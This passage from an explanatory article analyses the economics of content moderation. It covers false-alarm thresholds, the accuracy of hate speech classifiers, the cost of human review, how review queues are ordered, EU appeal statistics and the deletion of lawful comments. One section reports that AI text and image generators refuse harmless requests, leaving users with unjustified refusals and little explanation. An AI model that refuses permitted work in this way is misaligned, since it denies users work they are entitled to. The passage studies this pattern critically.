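However, the cost of a false alarm may fall too. A harmless post that the platform removes after a day has already reached most of its audience. If *C* and *R* shrink at the same rate, the threshold stays at 9%. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) uses a model of this kind. In it, keeping a harmful post and removing a harmless one both have a cost in every period that people would view the post, so the choice between them doesn't depend on how long the post has left. The remaining audience does affect whether the post is worth a human reviewer's time. In practice, some costs of a false alarm, such as a penalty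 on the account or the effort of appealing, don't shrink, so the threshold should still rise somewhat.

For dangerous instructions, the threshold rises sharply at delivery. If a refusal does 1 unit of harm and the instructions could do 10,000, the provider should refuse at any probability above 0.01%. Once the user has the instructions, *R* is close to zero and the threshold is nearly 100%.

### A million posts

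Suppose a platform checks a million posts before publication and 0.29% are harmful. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) found that an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful across eight languages. Suppose also that the monitor catches 80% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would flag 2,320 harmful posts and about 9,970 harmless ones, so its precision would be 19%. Blocking everything it flags is worthwhile only if the average harmful post does at least 4.3 times as much damage as a false alarm.

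Now suppose the platform publishes everything and checks only the most popular 1% of posts, once each has received half of its eventual engagement. In the Northeastern study of Facebook, the top 1% of English posts received 58% of all engagement. The same monitor would wrongly flag about 100 posts, but it would prevent only 23% of the harm (80% of half of 58%).

| | Check everything before publication | Check the top 1% halfway through |
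|---|---|---|
| Posts checked | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful posts flagged | 2,320 | 23 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 9,970 | 100 |
| Harm prevented | 80% | 23% |
| Harmless engagement lost | 1% | 0.29% |

The second approach prevents about 29 times as much harm per false alarm. But each of those false alarms affects a popular post, so under both approaches the share of harm prevented is 80 times the share of harmless engagement lost (last two rows). Waiting therefore leaves the trade-off between harmful and harmless views unchanged, but far fewer people suffer a wrong decision, and few enough posts need checking that humans can do it.

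The calculation assumes that harm is proportional to engagement, that harmful posts spread like other posts, and that the monitor is as accurate on popular posts as on others. It also assumes that the platform can identify the top 1% of posts by the halfway point, which is optimistic because forecasts of spread are so uncertain. If the platform recognised only half of those posts in time, it would prevent about 12% of the harm.

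### How well classifiers find hate speech

Recall of 80% with 1% false alarms would be far better than what Tonneau and colleagues measured on real tweets. They sampled 540,000 tweets from all public tweets posted on one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four countries. Three native speakers labelled each tweet according to Twitter's policy on hateful conduct. The researchers estimate that people posted about 225,000 hateful tweets in the eight languages that day, and that someone who reads 200 tweets a day would see a hateful one roughly every two days.

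About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months later. The 20.4% that were gone include tweets that users deleted themselves, so Twitter removed fewer than that. Account suspensions, which were certainly Twitter's doing, accounted for 8.6%. After the researchers controlled for differences between tweets and accounts, hateful tweets were at most slightly more likely to disappear than neutral ones. Scam tweets were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral ones, and adult content was 17 points more likely. Twitter was no more likely to remove violent hate than other hate, although the sample contained too few violent tweets to rule out a modest difference. It was also no more likely to remove hateful tweets that had drawn more engagement.

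Elon Musk bought Twitter during those five months, but the old moderation team stayed for about the first month, when most removals would normally happen. Tonneau and colleagues therefore attribute the low rate mainly to the earlier management.

They then tested whether software could have done better. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 caught most of the hateful tweets, but only by flagging a great many harmless ones. The most common cause of false alarms was offensive language that didn't attack a protected group, which made up 38% of the tweets with the highest scores. Other false alarms came from people quoting hate speech to criticise it. Newer models may do better, but the annotators agreed only moderately on which tweets were hateful, so the definition itself limits how consistent any model can be.

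The classifiers were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. In a million tweets with 2,900 hateful ones, the top 3.2% would be 32,000 tweets, of which about 1,450 would be hateful. If a platform removed all 32,000 automatically, more than 95% of the removals would be mistakes. But a human reviewer reading them would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 among tweets picked at random from the full million.

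These tweets predate ChatGPT's release, and people wrote most of them. AI makes it easy to reword an attack on a group politely, which might lower its rank, so the 3.2% figure may not hold for AI-written hate.

### What human review would cost

Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which reviewers start with the tweets that are most likely to be hateful and to be widely seen:

*priority = hatefulness score × log(1 + engagement in the first ten minutes)*

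The logarithm stops a few viral tweets from crowding out everything else. The researchers assumed each reviewer reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours and three people read every tweet, so each reviewer adds capacity for about 267 tweets a day. At $20 an hour, reviewing a tweet costs 60 cents. Finding each hateful tweet would cost about $13 if reviewers read only the top 3.2%, compared with about $207 if they read in random order.

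With the number of moderators the company reported in 2023, this system would prevent an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate across six languages. Exposure would fall meaningfully in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. The table gives the cost of preventing more exposure, at a review rate of 100 tweets an hour.

| Goal | Reviewers per tweet | Moderators, eight languages | Cost, eight languages | Cost, English | Cost, German |
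|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 3 | 21,665 | 7.9% of revenue | 1.3% of revenue | $20.7 million |
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 1 | 7,222 | 2.6% of revenue | 0.4% of revenue | $6.9 million |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 26,654 | 16.6% of revenue | 8.2% of revenue | $13.6 million |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 8,885 | 5.5% of revenue | 2.7% of revenue | $4.5 million |

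The 7.9% is a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion, so it comes to about $400 million a year. Preventing a given share of exposure costs about half as much as finding the same share of hateful tweets, because two-thirds of those tweets drew no engagement in their first ten minutes and 11% of them drew 80% of the total. German is an exception, though its estimates are quite uncertain. Using one reviewer instead of three cuts the cost by two-thirds, but it would probably cause more false alarms because people often disagree about these tweets.

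The researchers conclude that effective moderation is affordable because it would cost far less than the maximum fines. Moderating all English-language tweets, for example, would cost 1.3% of revenue, while Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of global turnover. The researchers acknowledge that regulators have been slow to impose such fines.

The estimates of prevented exposure are probably too optimistic. The system uses a tweet's first ten minutes of engagement to rank it, then counts that same engagement as prevented. If hateful tweets spread like the climate tweets, they would trigger 53% of their direct offspring in those ten minutes. Preventing "80% of exposure" would therefore prevent only about 37% of direct offspring, even if reviewers acted immediately afterwards. The cost estimates also leave out management, training and computing.

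### Which post to review first

Platforms already use several rules to order the review queue. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025), a study with two authors from Meta, describes three. The first ranks posts by how likely they are to break the platform's policies. The second multiplies that probability by recent views, and the third multiplies it by the views the post is still expected to get.

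All three can waste reviewers' time on posts that are about to stop getting views. In the study's example, one text post and one video arrive in each period, and a reviewer can check only one item per period. An unchecked text post gets 2 views in each of five periods, for a total of 10. An unchecked video gets 3 views in its first period, after which half of the videos get no more and the other half get 6 in each of the next four, for an expected total of 15. Ranking by expected views therefore always puts the new video first, and the unchecked text posts get 10 views per period. If the reviewer instead waits one period and checks only the videos that are still getting views, every video gets 3 views first, but the reviewer has time for half of the text posts. Views of unchecked posts then fall to an average of 8 per period.

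Gocmen and colleagues turn this idea into a simple score:

*priority = probability of violation × (views in the last period + predicted remaining views, up to a cap)*

The cap reflects the platform's option to review a post later if the views start to arrive, so a post that might get a million more views is not a million times more urgent. In simulations with real YouTube viewing histories and invented violation probabilities, the score reduced views of violating videos by at least 3.6% compared with existing rules. It could instead match those rules' results with 11–20% fewer reviewer hours.

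Reviewers' time is scarce. Lykouris and Weng cite figures showing that Facebook had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts per reviewer. Many platforms automatically remove posts that score above one cut-off, keep those that score below another, and send the rest to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng argue that fixed cut-offs work badly because the workload varies. Their system sends a post to a reviewer only if the likely harm from leaving the decision to the AI exceeds the harm from lengthening the queue, so the threshold for review rises when the queue is long.

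Their system also sends reviewers some posts mainly to improve the classifier. Without these, reviewers would see only the posts that the classifier labeled with low confidence. If its high-confidence labels were wrong for a whole category, such as jokes in a particular dialect, nobody would correct them and the same false alarms would continue.

### Who pays for the mistake

When a generator wrongly refuses a request, the user loses some time and perhaps a useful answer. Nobody else sees the refusal, and the user can rephrase the request or try another tool. For this reason, *C* is usually lower at the generator than on a platform. But the user may never learn why the request was refused. A detailed explanation would help honest users rephrase it, but would also help others get around the filter.

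*I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines the moderation policies of 14 tools that generate text or images, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney. The policies, collected in late 2024, covered what was forbidden and what could happen to users who broke the rules, but usually gave little detail on how to appeal. The researchers also read Reddit discussions about creative work with six tools. Filters often stopped malicious requests, but users also described refusals that seemed unjustified and a lack of help in understanding or challenging them. People who complain on Reddit aren't a representative sample, so the study can't show how often tools refuse harmless requests.

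When a generator refuses a request, outsiders can't easily find out whether the refusal was a false alarm. Gao and colleagues note that ChatGPT turned down more than 250,000 requests for images of US political campaigns before the 2024 election. Some of those images might have been deceptive and others satirical, but no one can check because they were never made. Hu and colleagues count every block of a harmless prompt as a failure, whatever the model would have answered, which is a sensible way to measure how false alarms affect users.

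When a platform wrongly removes a post, the poster loses an audience and sometimes an account or income. But posters have more rights than chatbot users, at least in the European Union. According to the European Commission's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms*, services that host users' content must give clear and specific reasons for removing it, and users can challenge the decision. It is less clear what users can do when a chatbot wrongly refuses a prompt. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). That brings stricter supervision, but there is still no post to restore.

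### What appeals show

European users have challenged a very large number of content moderation decisions. The table combines two sets of figures from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) with two from *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an independent tally of the reports that platforms must publish.

| Who decided the appeal | Period | Appeals | Decided in the user's favour |
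|---|---|---|---|
| The platforms | First two years of the law | 165 million | 30% |
| The platforms | Second half of 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| Out-of-court bodies | First half of 2025 | More than 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
| Out-of-court bodies | Second half of 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% |

None of these percentages is a false alarm rate, because they cover only decisions that someone challenged. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts and 100 of the removals are mistakes. If users appeal 30 of the mistaken removals and 20 of the correct ones, a perfect review would reverse 60% of the appealed removals, although only 10% of all removals were mistakes.

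Reversal rates also vary widely between companies. In the second half of 2025, TikTok reversed 46.2% of challenged decisions and YouTube 9.6%. The shopping site SHEIN reversed 93.5%, but that figure has little to do with harmful speech. YouTube reported about 1.5 million suspensions for plainly unfounded complaints, so a low reversal rate may partly reflect many weak appeals.

The out-of-court figures need even more caution. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, report that all eleven certified bodies are free for users, while the platform pays whether it wins or loses. They argue that this rewards handling many cases over handling them well. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes many default decisions, in which the user won because the platform never supplied the disputed content. Such a win doesn't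 show that the removal was wrong. Glismann (2026), in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, reports that the centre judged the platform's decision wrong in more than 1,700 cases, but these include cases where the platform left up posts it should have removed.

Few people go on to an out-of-court dispute, with about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Complicated forms can also discourage people earlier in the process. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that on 30 November the Commission gave Meta four months to simplify reporting and appeals. Reaching the tool for reporting illegal content had taken 11 to 20 clicks, and Meta must cut that to two.

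A successful appeal often comes too late to undo the damage. On Facebook, posts get about 90% of their engagement within 30 hours. If the platform wrongly removes a post after one hour and restores it two days later, the post misses the period when it would have received most of its engagement. Reducing a doubtful post's visibility during review has the same drawback if the review takes days.

### Lawful comments that disappeared

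The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that campaigns for free expression, also measured over-removal in *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024). It collected almost 1.3 million comments from 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in the summer of 2023. Within two weeks, 43,497 had disappeared, and legal experts assessed whether the deleted comments they examined broke national law.

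| Country and platform | Comments that disappeared | Lawful share of those |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 99.7% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 98.9% |
| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 92.1% |
| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 87.5% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 94.6% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 94.6% |

The study's most worrying finding is that, on average, more than 56% of the deleted comments were ordinary expressions of opinion, with no attack or hate speech in them. Some of these deletions may not have been false alarms. The study could not tell whether the platform, the page owner or the commenter had deleted a comment, and it is not a false alarm when commenters delete their own remarks. Lawful comments can also break a platform's rules, as spam and many insults do. The Commission reports that platforms based 99% of their decisions in the first half of 2025 on their own terms,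 not on illegality.

The think tank suggests that the German figures may reflect a former law that threatened platforms with large fines for leaving illegal content up. YouTube comments disappeared most often in Germany, but Facebook comments disappeared about twice as often in France as in Germany. Tonneau and colleagues found that hateful tweets in German were no more likely to be removed than those in the languages of countries without such a law. The fines may have affected some companies more than others, or page owners may have done much of the deleting.
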